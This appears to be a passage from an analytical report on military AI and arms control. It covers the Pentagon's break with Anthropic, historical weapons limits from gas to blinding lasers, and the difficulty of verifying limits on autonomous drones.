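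OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "red lines", including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract allows all lawful purposes, and it forbids the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to those rules would not weaken it.

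A more practical barrier is that the models run only in the cloud, on systems that OpenAI monitors, and not on the weapons themselves. This would keep them out of a border drone with no radio link, but it may not keep them out of headquarters software that picks targets and assigns drones to them. OpenAI relies on its safety filters and its own security-cleared staff to prevent that use.

In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to an interview with its technology chief, Emil Michael (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael claimed that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He also said it had been a mistake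 to rely on a single model. Michael is hardly a neutral judge, but the military did largely replace Claude in about half a year.

So neither this refusal nor Google's made the United States as a whole hold back, because several American companies make competing products. A refusal would have more effect if one company were far ahead, or if all the leading companies refused together. These cases provide no evidence about whether China would respond to American restraint, since the United States never showed any.

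Anthropic's refusal may have had smaller effects. The Pentagon stated publicly that it did not want weapons without human involvement, OpenAI published more of its contract than defence suppliers usually do, and an obscure contract clause became the subject of a national debate. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the refusal.

The cost to Anthropic is clearer. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Hegseth had designated the company under two different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other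 by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Both sides were therefore worried about reliability, Anthropic because a weapon might attack the wrong people and the Pentagon because a supplier's limits might stop a system in the middle of a battle.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Vincent reported in October that seventeen former officials from both parties had backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". If the ruling stands, the next company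 that wants to keep its AI out of autonomous weapons will risk losing far more than one contract.

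## When rivals have limited weapons together

Google and Anthropic refused military work without any promise that their competitors would refuse it too. Governments have usually wanted such a promise before giving up a weapon. One limit that they shared held between the major powers through the Second World War, while others collapsed within weeks of a war starting. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, by Scharre and Lamberth (2022), surveys this history, beginning with ancient bans on poisoned arrows. (Paul Scharre is the analyst who warned of a "flash war".)

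Five factors explain much of the difference: how useful the weapon was, whether rivals could detect cheating, whether they could punish it, whether the line between allowed and forbidden was clear, and what happened under the stress of war.

| Limit | Useful weapon? | Cheating visible? | Could rivals punish it? | Clear line? | Under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Not at first | Yes | Yes, in kind | Yes | Failed within weeks |
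| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930 and 1936 | Very | Yes | Yes, in kind | No | Failed within weeks |
| Poison gas, 1925 | Somewhat | Yes, once used | Only if they had gas | Yes | Mostly held between major powers |
| Battleships, 1922 | Very | Mostly | Yes, by building | Yes | Lapsed before the war |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, with more missiles | Mostly | Lasted 30 years, untested by war |
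| Multiple warheads, 1972 | Very | Only during tests | Yes, by building | None agreed | No limit to test |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Slightly | Yes, once used | Partly | Yes | Has held so far |

### Bombs from the air and attacks by submarine

At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons. They feared that airships would fly over the front and attack undefended cities. William Crozier, an American delegate, wanted the ban to be temporary because later aircraft might bomb accurately enough to shorten wars. Some supporters of autonomous weapons make a similar argument today.

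A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany and France stayed out. Italy dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya in 1911, and a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège early in the First World War, killing nine civilians. Governments had accepted the ban when bombing from the air hardly worked, and they ignored it once aircraft improved.

The rules on submarines failed for a different reason. Under the old law of the sea, a warship could sink a merchant ship only after warning it and getting the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning is easy to ram or shoot, and it has no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly obeyed the law at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on submarines that chased them, and Germany began sinking ships without warning.

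Governments nevertheless wrote the same rule into treaties in 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered his submarines to follow it on the day Britain declared war in 1939. Within weeks, Germany was allowing attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship, including those that used their radios when stopped, since a radio call could bring British warships. The US Navy dropped the rule hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule but did not lengthen his sentence for it, partly because Britain and the United States had fought the same way.

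The rule required submarine crews to give up the surprise that made submarines useful. A rule requiring an operator to approve every drone attack could fail in the same way, because it would stop drones from attacking when jamming cuts their link to the operator, which is when armies most need them to work alone.

Another weakness of limits on bombing cities was that an accident could end them. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted an appeal from President Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, since Poland could do little in return. Britain and Germany held back from deliberate attacks on each other's cities for almost a year, although their crews could not hit a factory without hitting the houses around it. On August 24, 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return,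 Hitler promised to "eradicate" British cities, and the restraint ended.

An autonomous weapon that attacked the wrong target could end a limit in much the same way. The risk is greatest if the limit depends on the weapon's intended target, because the victim will see only what was hit.

### Why armies held back their gas

The Hague conference of 1899 also banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres from canisters that soldiers opened by hand, and argued that this was legal because it had fired no projectiles. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the war. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead.

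The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war, though many states kept the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. All the major powers had stocks of gas in the Second World War, but they did not use it against one another on any significant scale. By then commanders knew that gas was unlikely to win a battle and that the enemy would respond with its own. Germany had new nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too.

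Scharre and Lamberth think the rule's simplicity also helped. They borrow the idea from Schelling, who pointed out that "some gas" raises endless questions about how much and where, which "no gas" avoids. Governments could also keep gas in guarded depots, but bombers were in use every night, so a lost crew could break a limit that its government wanted to keep.

This restraint did not protect people who could not retaliate. An army may hold back its gas when retaliation would hurt it more than the gas would help, but it can use gas without that risk against an enemy that has no way to hit back. Italy sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Japan used gas against China, and Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust. Much later, Bashar al-Assad's government used it against Syrians. If only fear of retaliation upheld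 a ban on person-hunting drones, the ban would probably protect large armies from each other but not rebels or small states.

### Counting ships and missiles

Limits on numbers apply in peacetime, so soldiers do not have to obey them in the middle of a battle. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 to avoid a ruinously expensive arms race. The treaty had no inspectors, and the signatories hardly needed any for battleships, which take years to build in large shipyards.

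The competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. A second treaty limited them in 1930, but some Japanese cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed, and outsiders could not weigh them. Japanese planners also disliked the 5 to 3 ratio between the American fleet and their own. They thought an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender's, and this ratio would make the American fleet 1.67 times as strong as Japan's. The 10 to 7 ratio Japan had asked for would have made it 1.43 times as strong, which was below that threshold.

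In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. It had held back the race for 14 years, but it could not last with a member that wanted to dominate East Asia. The notice period gave the other powers time to respond, though the United States used it badly at first, since it had not yet built all the smaller ships the treaties allowed it.

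The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 lasted longer. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for shooting down long-range missiles, and later to one. The limits were meant to keep either side from defending its whole country, which would have increased the reward for striking first. Neither side gave up much, because a rival could defeat such a defense fairly cheaply by building more missiles. The United States closed its only site within months of finishing it.

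Cheating was also easy to see. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, when it admitted it and took the radar down. One radar could not have protected the country from thousands of warheads, so the United States could safely spend six years arguing about it.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew, citing the new risk of attack from North Korea and Iran, which the treaty did not bind. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, including the Poseidon nuclear drone, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

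The talks that produced the ABM Treaty failed to limit a more useful weapon, the missile that carries several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States had begun testing such missiles in 1968. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles can destroy only 500 of the enemy's. If each carries three, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 667 and have 333 left.

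In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed limits on missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads, but on terms the other was almost sure to refuse. The United States proposed to ban tests and deployment, but wanted inspectors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had not yet tested such missiles, so it proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

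The Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973, and both countries more than doubled their long-range warheads during the 1970s. Henry Kissinger, the main American negotiator, said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully. (A MIRVed missile is one with multiple warheads.)

This failure most closely resembles the problem with drones. Satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads a missile carried, much as they can count drones today but cannot see the software. A second SALT agreement, in 1979, partly solved this by counting every missile as carrying several warheads if its type had been tested with them. States could similarly count a drone model as autonomous if its maker had ever tested it without an operator. But a missile test is visible from far away, while a drone test may look the same whether or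 not someone is flying the drone.

### The ban on blinding lasers

People who want to ban autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers, because governments adopted it before any army had used the weapon in war. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland first proposed outlawing laser attacks on people. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts on the weapons, their medical effects and the law.

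In January 1995 only the United States still openly opposed a new treaty banning blinding lasers. That spring a Chinese company offered a portable laser for sale, advertising in a leaflet that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind someone a kilometre away. These developments convinced governments that had ignored the issue to take it seriously. After a campaign by Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress, the Pentagon changed its position on September 1, and the CCW conference adopted the ban six weeks later.

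The ban on blinding lasers covers only those "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and kill them. The United States insisted on keeping other military lasers legal, as Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) points out. Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) reports that no state had yet used a blinding laser in armed conflict.

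### What scholars conclude

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a limit succeeds when states want it and it is practical. States are more likely to want it if the weapon seems horrible or destabilising and adds little to what they already have. It is more practical if the line is simple, soldiers can obey it in battle, rivals can see whether others are obeying, and few states have to agree. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to matter very little. States have broken treaties and kept informal promises, depending mostly on how they expected their rivals to respond.

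They also find that complete bans work better than rules on use. Their table of past attempts includes three sets of rules that allow a weapon but regulate its use, covering submarines, landmines and incendiary weapons, and none was a clear success. In 2016 Human Rights Watch made a similar argument for banning autonomous weapons outright, saying that observers would then not have to judge whether each attack had followed the rules.

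The American-Soviet treaties are an exception, because they had complicated rules and still worked for years. But only two governments had to agree on them, and the rules applied in peacetime.

This explanation is persuasive, but partly because it is made in hindsight. Nobody can measure in advance how horrible a weapon will seem. Scharre and Lamberth themselves find it hard to explain why states banned lasers that blind soldiers but not weapons that kill them. The theory is more useful for identifying limits that will probably fail than for predicting which will succeed.

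Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, is more pessimistic about autonomous weapons. She combined her own research with that of another scholar, Sean Watts, to list 12 conditions that make a ban more likely to work. She found that only one of them, pressure from campaigners, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, which she compared to crossbows and submarines. (Two medieval popes banned crossbows, and European armies went on using them.)

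Crootof was responding to Human Rights Watch, which had argued that a weapon's power to transform war makes a ban more necessary. That may be true, but the same power also gives states a reason to refuse a ban. Crootof's list gives less reason for pessimism about narrower limits, and she thinks states may regulate a weapon that they won't prohibit.

In a 2019 article, the international law researcher Matthijs Maas drew lessons for military AI from nuclear weapons. One lesson is that shared norms can slow a weapon's spread once states build them into institutions. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them now. However, nuclear weapons are also hard to make, because they require rare materials and large factories. An agreement to restrict exports of missiles and large drones has been much less successful, because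 so many countries can now make drones.

Maas's second lesson is that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. The Red Cross meetings on lasers are one example, and the ABM Treaty may be another. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defending one's country against missiles was plainly moral. American and Soviet scientists had been discussing the dangers of such defences at private conferences, and in 1972 the Soviet government signed the treaty. The scientists probably helped, although the cost of the defences and doubts about whether they would work also mattered.

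The third lesson is a warning that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another. Maas concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. If he is right, a treaty that only requires a person to approve attacks would leave much of the danger in place. Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates might prevent more accidents.

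McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that some analysts think nuclear comparisons distract from what is new about AI. Fujimoto and Benz use the comparison but list three differences that make the SALT talks harder to copy: private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons; AI needs much less physical infrastructure; and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

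### Do states only limit what they don't want?

The record may make arms control look more effective than it is, because states choose which weapons to limit. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states obey most treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. Suppose states ban ten weapons and keep eight of the bans, an apparent success rate of 80 percent. If armies never had much use for seven of the eight weapons they gave up, only three of the ten bans required real restraint, and states kept one of those three.

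The laser ban fits this criticism well. In October 1995 the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser, on which the Army had spent $23 million. A spokesman said it was of little real value and needed a backpack so heavy that the soldier could carry nothing else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. Human Rights Watch had found reports of laser weapon programmes in eight countries but believed none had fielded the weapons in significant numbers. By comparison, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for a single year.

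But states have sometimes limited weapons they valued. Five naval powers agreed to limit battleships when these were the most prized weapons of their day. The threat of gas alone slows an enemy by forcing its soldiers to fight in masks, yet armies in the Second World War fought without it. A ban on a weapon that hardly works can also matter later, if the weapon improves. Lasers have become lighter and cheaper since blinding laser weapons were banned in 1995, so weight no longer explains why armies don't use them to blind people.

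States therefore find it easier to agree to limit a weapon they aren't interested in, but the limit's later success is then less impressive. The best time to agree may be while a weapon is still unproven. That time is running out for autonomous drones, and it has probably passed for some types.

### Four possible limits on AI weapons

The first four of the five questions give very different answers for four limits that states might adopt:

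| Limit on | How useful is the weapon? | Could rivals see cheating? | Could they punish it? | Is the line clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All autonomous weapons | Very | Rarely | Yes, in kind | No |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Fairly | Rarely | Yes, if they could build them | Fairly |
| Autonomous weapons that threaten nuclear forces | Very, for some navies | Partly | Yes, with more missiles | No |
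| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Hardly, for most states | Almost never | Hardly | Fairly |

A ban on all autonomous weapons most resembles the attempts to ban submarines. Britain proposed banning submarines in the talks of 1921 and 1922, but France and others refused to give up a useful weapon. States would probably refuse a ban on autonomous weapons too, especially if it covered Phalanx guns and other automatic defences. Cheating would also be harder to detect than it was with submarines, because an autonomous drone may look the same as a piloted one. The prospects are better in one respect, because piloted drones can already do much of what autonomous ones can, while no other ship could do a submarine's work.

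Campaigners compare a ban on autonomous weapons that target people to the ban on blinding lasers, because both are narrow and leave related technology legal. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer (2016) thought states might agree to allow autonomous attacks only on equipment. But he warned that the laser comparison "carries only so far", since autonomous weapons have more military value than blinding lasers.

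Poison gas is a closer precedent. "No machine chooses a person to kill" is nearly as simple a line as "no gas", although a drone that attacks a truck will usually kill the driver too. Gas also had some military value, and armies that could retaliate in kind gave each other a reason to hold back. The comparison fails mainly because soldiers know when they have been gassed, but they may never learn whether a pilot or a program chose to kill a comrade. Governments also kept their gas in depots, whereas they would keep their drones at the front, where a unit under attack could switch off the requirement for human approval.

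A limit on autonomous weapons that threaten nuclear forces most resembles the ABM Treaty. Both protect each side's ability to retaliate, and few governments would have to agree. But the treaty limited large radars and missile sites, which satellites can watch. Underwater sensors are hidden, and navies also use them against ordinary submarines. In the talks that led to a 1971 treaty on the seabed, the Soviet Union proposed banning all military installations there. The United States rejected the proposal, partly because it would have covered American sensors used to track submarines.

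Better software could also turn existing sensors into a serious threat to missile submarines, much as multiple warheads made existing missiles more dangerous without adding launchers. A treaty between only two powers might not last. North Korea and Iran, which were outside the ABM Treaty, gave the United States a reason to leave it. An agreement that left out China would have a much larger gap.

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons most resembles the ban on blinding lasers, because most of the states involved would be giving up something they hardly want. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes. Violations would be harder to detect, however, because doctors can examine blinded soldiers but a rival can't see inside a launch system. The states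 with the least secure arsenals would also have the most reason to reject the ban or cheat on it.

Even so, a state could safely keep this promise without being sure that its rival was keeping it. If the rival secretly automates its launch decisions, the state can still retaliate with people in charge. The rival's system might fire by mistake, but copying the rival would only add to that danger. If each system had a 0.6 percent chance of firing by mistake in a year, a second system would raise the total risk to about 1.2 percent.

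## Checking limits on software

Most limits on AI weapons are dangerous to keep if rivals don't keep them too. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is an exception. For the other limits, governments want verification, a way to check that rivals are complying. Autonomy is unusually hard to check because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one that looks the same.

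### Inspecting a border drone

Suppose the defender and its neighbour agree that an operator must approve every drone attack on a person. The defender fits its 300 border drones with radios, and the neighbour sends inspectors to the depot.

The inspectors start by counting the drones and measuring their batteries and explosive charges to estimate roughly how far each drone can fly and what it can destroy. They then open a few drones and find a camera, a radio and a processor good enough to recognise targets. This is weak evidence of cheating, because piloted drones use the same parts to navigate and to fly the last stretch to a target. A drone with neither a radio nor a cable would be clear evidence, since no operator could approve its attacks. But radios are cheap, so a state that wanted to cheat could install one and have the software ignore it.

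Most armies would refuse to let inspectors read a drone's software, and even full access may not show whether the drone will stay within its limits. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that a permitted drone may already find, track and rank targets, and need a person only to approve the attack. Removing that step could be as simple as changing a setting. The part that recognises people is a neural network, which consists of millions of numbers, and no expert can reliably tell from them everything the drone might do. A test flight in which the drone waits for its operator's approval shows only how it behaves on its current settings.

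A state could change its drones' software the night after they pass inspection. At ten minutes per drone, ten technicians could load a different version onto 300 drones in five hours. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, accepts that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack autonomously.

Inspectors have had better tools for checking limits on nuclear missiles than on software, because no instrument can measure whether a drone will wait for its operator. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

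### Why inspections are dangerous to accept

More intrusive inspections would catch more cheating, but they might also help the inspecting state attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

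Suppose the defender would gain 30 by secretly making its drones autonomous if it went undetected, but lose 20 if the neighbour caught it. Cheating is worthwhile unless the neighbour has at least a 60 percent chance of catching it (30/50). Counting drones might provide a 10 percent chance, and unannounced software checks at every depot might provide 70 percent. But the neighbour would also learn from the software how the drones recognise soldiers and how to fool them. If that raised its chance of taking the border town from 0.4 to 0.6, an attack would again be worth +10 to the neighbour. There may be no inspection that is both thorough enough for the neighbour and safe enough for the defender.

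The argument implies that distrust alone doesn't prevent agreements. If inspectors could learn only about cheating, even bitter enemies could always reach a deal, because each could watch the other closely at no risk and save the cost of an arms race.

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office was also responsible for his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A state that refuses to show its drone software may likewise be hiding only the software's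 weaknesses.

The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes design inspections that check compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect real secrets. In a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home can make such agreements possible.

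### The "dead zone"

Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses use them. If a technology is widely used, an inspector who looks at one weapon may learn about many others.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
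| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles in the 1970s | Possible with little inspection: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear fuel plants | "Dead zone": drones, cyberweapons, satellites |

States have reached an agreement on only one of the five technologies in the dead zone, biotechnology, and the Soviet Union secretly broke that biological weapons treaty. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too.

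The five cases provide less evidence than their number suggests. One is motor vehicles, which few governments have tried to limit, and drones have been in the group only since 2006. Anti-satellite weapons are a better test, because American and Soviet negotiators tried to limit them three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet officials wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it.

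AI weapons probably fit the dead zone even better than Vaynman and Volpe's argument implies. They ask whether outsiders can tell a military drone from a civilian one, but inspectors checking a limit on autonomy would have to tell two military drones apart. Armies may also run the same software on many kinds of drone, so an inspector who read the software on one drone would learn how a whole fleet finds its targets.

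Better spying may not help much either. Coe and Vaynman credit new satellites with making the 1972 missile agreement possible. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on a change in the missiles, which moved into silos and stopped looking like space rockets. If they are right, better surveillance is of little use until weapons can be told apart from civilian technology.

### Limits on what outsiders can see

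Negotiators have five main kinds of check to choose from:

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on numbers, range, payload or location | Forces that are too large or too close | How many drones there are, and where | Proven for tanks and aircraft, harder for small drones |
| Sealed records of human approval | Registered drones attacking without an operator | Almost nothing at the time, some tactics later | A design that still needs testing |
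| Examination after an incident | Some forbidden attacks | Whatever survives the explosion | In use, often inconclusive |
| Guarantees built into chips | Unapproved software | Little, if the design is sound | Partly available in data centres, speculative on drones |
| Monitoring of computing facilities | Large training runs | Locations, perhaps commercial secrets | Inspections possible now, remote checks still new |

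A ban on all armed drones would be the easiest rule to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. Altmann thinks it is too late for that, since around 40 countries already have them. A limit on numbers, range or payload is more realistic. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, now defunct, used inspections to check numbers of tanks and combat aircraft. But a state can evade such limits on drones by hiding small ones in any warehouse, fitting larger batteries, or adding explosives to civilian models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states could check a promise not to build huge drone fleets without any special technology, but it also raises a concern about civilian drones.

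Limits on where drones are kept make a secret software update much less dangerous, even though they don't restrict autonomy. If the defender keeps its short-range drones 200 kilometres from the border, trucks driving at 50 kilometres an hour need four hours to bring them there. A neighbour that watches the roads gets some warning, even if it doesn't know which software the drones carry.

Tests can also reveal a programme. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need large trials that would be difficult to conceal. Their argument is more convincing for a swarm that attacks warships than for a quadcopter, which a company can test indoors.

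### Sealed records of human approval

Since nobody can confirm in advance that a drone will wait for its operator, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether it did:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the command, and who was responsible.
2. A program turns this record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. Nobody can work back from the code to the record.
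3. A sealed "glass box", whose design is public, stores the code with the time of the command. It sends a copy to a second box on the drone, which logs when the weapon fired. The command has to come before the shot.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections. Months later it picks some attacks, at random or because they looked suspicious, asks for the full records and checks them against the codes.

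A one-way attack drone destroys its own data recorder, so it would have to send its data to the control station just before impact. Jamming could interrupt that, and an honest army would then have the same gap in its records as a cheating one.

A state could also leave some drones off the register, or have operators approve targets without looking at them. Altmann suggests watching for reactions too fast for people and for swarms that split into more groups than the operators could control. If 300 drones attack within a minute and the army has 20 operators, each operator has approved a target every four seconds. This would show up in the records, but whether it broke the agreement would depend on how the agreement defined human control.

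The scheme wouldn't stop an army from preparing autonomous software in peacetime and loading it when a war begins. Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, but concede that other states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Cost is less of a problem, because armies already record their remote-controlled attacks and the software for making hashes is widely used. In 2024 Altmann wrote that researchers still had to build the boxes, test them and study systematically how a state might cheat.

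### Evidence from wreckage

The victim of an attack can examine the site without anyone's permission. A drone that comes down intact may have no radio, or its memory may show which version of the software it was running. Witnesses and videos can help show whether several drones changed course together faster than pilots could have steered them. The attacker can make this harder by having the drone wipe its memory, or can deny everything. The argument over whether drones in Libya chose their own targets has never been settled.

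Wreckage reveals even less about software used at headquarters. On February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that blamed old data in the Maven system, which still listed the school as a military compound. Investigators can identify a missile from its fragments, but they can't tell from them what a program recommended or how carefully an officer checked the recommendation.

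### Guarantees built into chips

A drone's own chip might let outsiders check its software. The chip computes a hash of the program it is running and signs it with a secret key, and an outsider compares the signed hash with that of the version on an agreed register. Some of Nvidia's data-centre chips already support this kind of check on their firmware, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on stopping chip smuggling. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering weapons' software, checking it repeatedly, and withdrawing a weapon's authorisation after an unapproved update. Such checks would detect a software change made by the technicians at the depot, provided that they left the chip in place.

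*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a tamper-resistant processor that could block forbidden uses. It calls the idea of putting one in a drone "still quite speculative". Someone would have to turn "a person must approve each attack" into a rule that a chip can check. An army could also swap in an unrestricted chip when war began, and outsiders couldn't rule this out without learning a good deal about the rest of the drone.

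Rivals would also have to trust the chips. The proposal includes thorough tests on one device in every thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it had tampered with all 300 border drones, the chance would be only 26 percent, so a small force would need a much larger share of its devices tested.

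Older chips are another problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that proposed methods for tracking and licensing AI chips don't exist on current hardware, and that many chips already in use can't be upgraded to support them.

### Monitoring large computing facilities

The most advanced AI models need large data centres, which are hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that inspectors could start visiting them now, although the work takes many people and can't be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as highly effective but intrusive. A newer method checks a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 kilometres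 away.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are computing. Inspectors can measure how far a nuclear plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and forbidden computations don't leave different physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that small secret data centres could escape verification.

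A drone developer wouldn't need a secret data centre. Suppose a model that recognises soldiers uses 10 billion calculations to process one picture, and three times as many to train on it. Training on a million pictures, each shown 100 times, takes 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations. One chip that does 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would finish in a little over eight hours. If inspectors watched only for training runs above 10²⁵ calculations, they would miss this one, which is about three million times smaller. The finished model then runs on the drone itself, without a data centre.

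Fujimoto and Benz propose research into limits on computing power that would apply only to military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely tied to danger in military systems than in AI generally. That could be true of software that plans campaigns or picks targets for a whole army, since it may depend on large models. It is doubtful for drones, because good battlefield footage is probably harder to get than chips.

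### When little inspection is enough

Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They regard such treaties as fragile, and their count doesn't show how many of them worked. But Gubrud and Altmann list several bans that states regularly respect without compliance measures. These include bans on bullets that expand in the body and on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, though armies gain little by breaking either.

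The naval treaties between the world wars also worked without inspectors, though they limited far more valuable weapons. Rivals could follow the building of a battleship through spies and newspapers in time to respond. Coe and Vaynman quote a British Admiralty view that "it would not be long" before it heard of a new one. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

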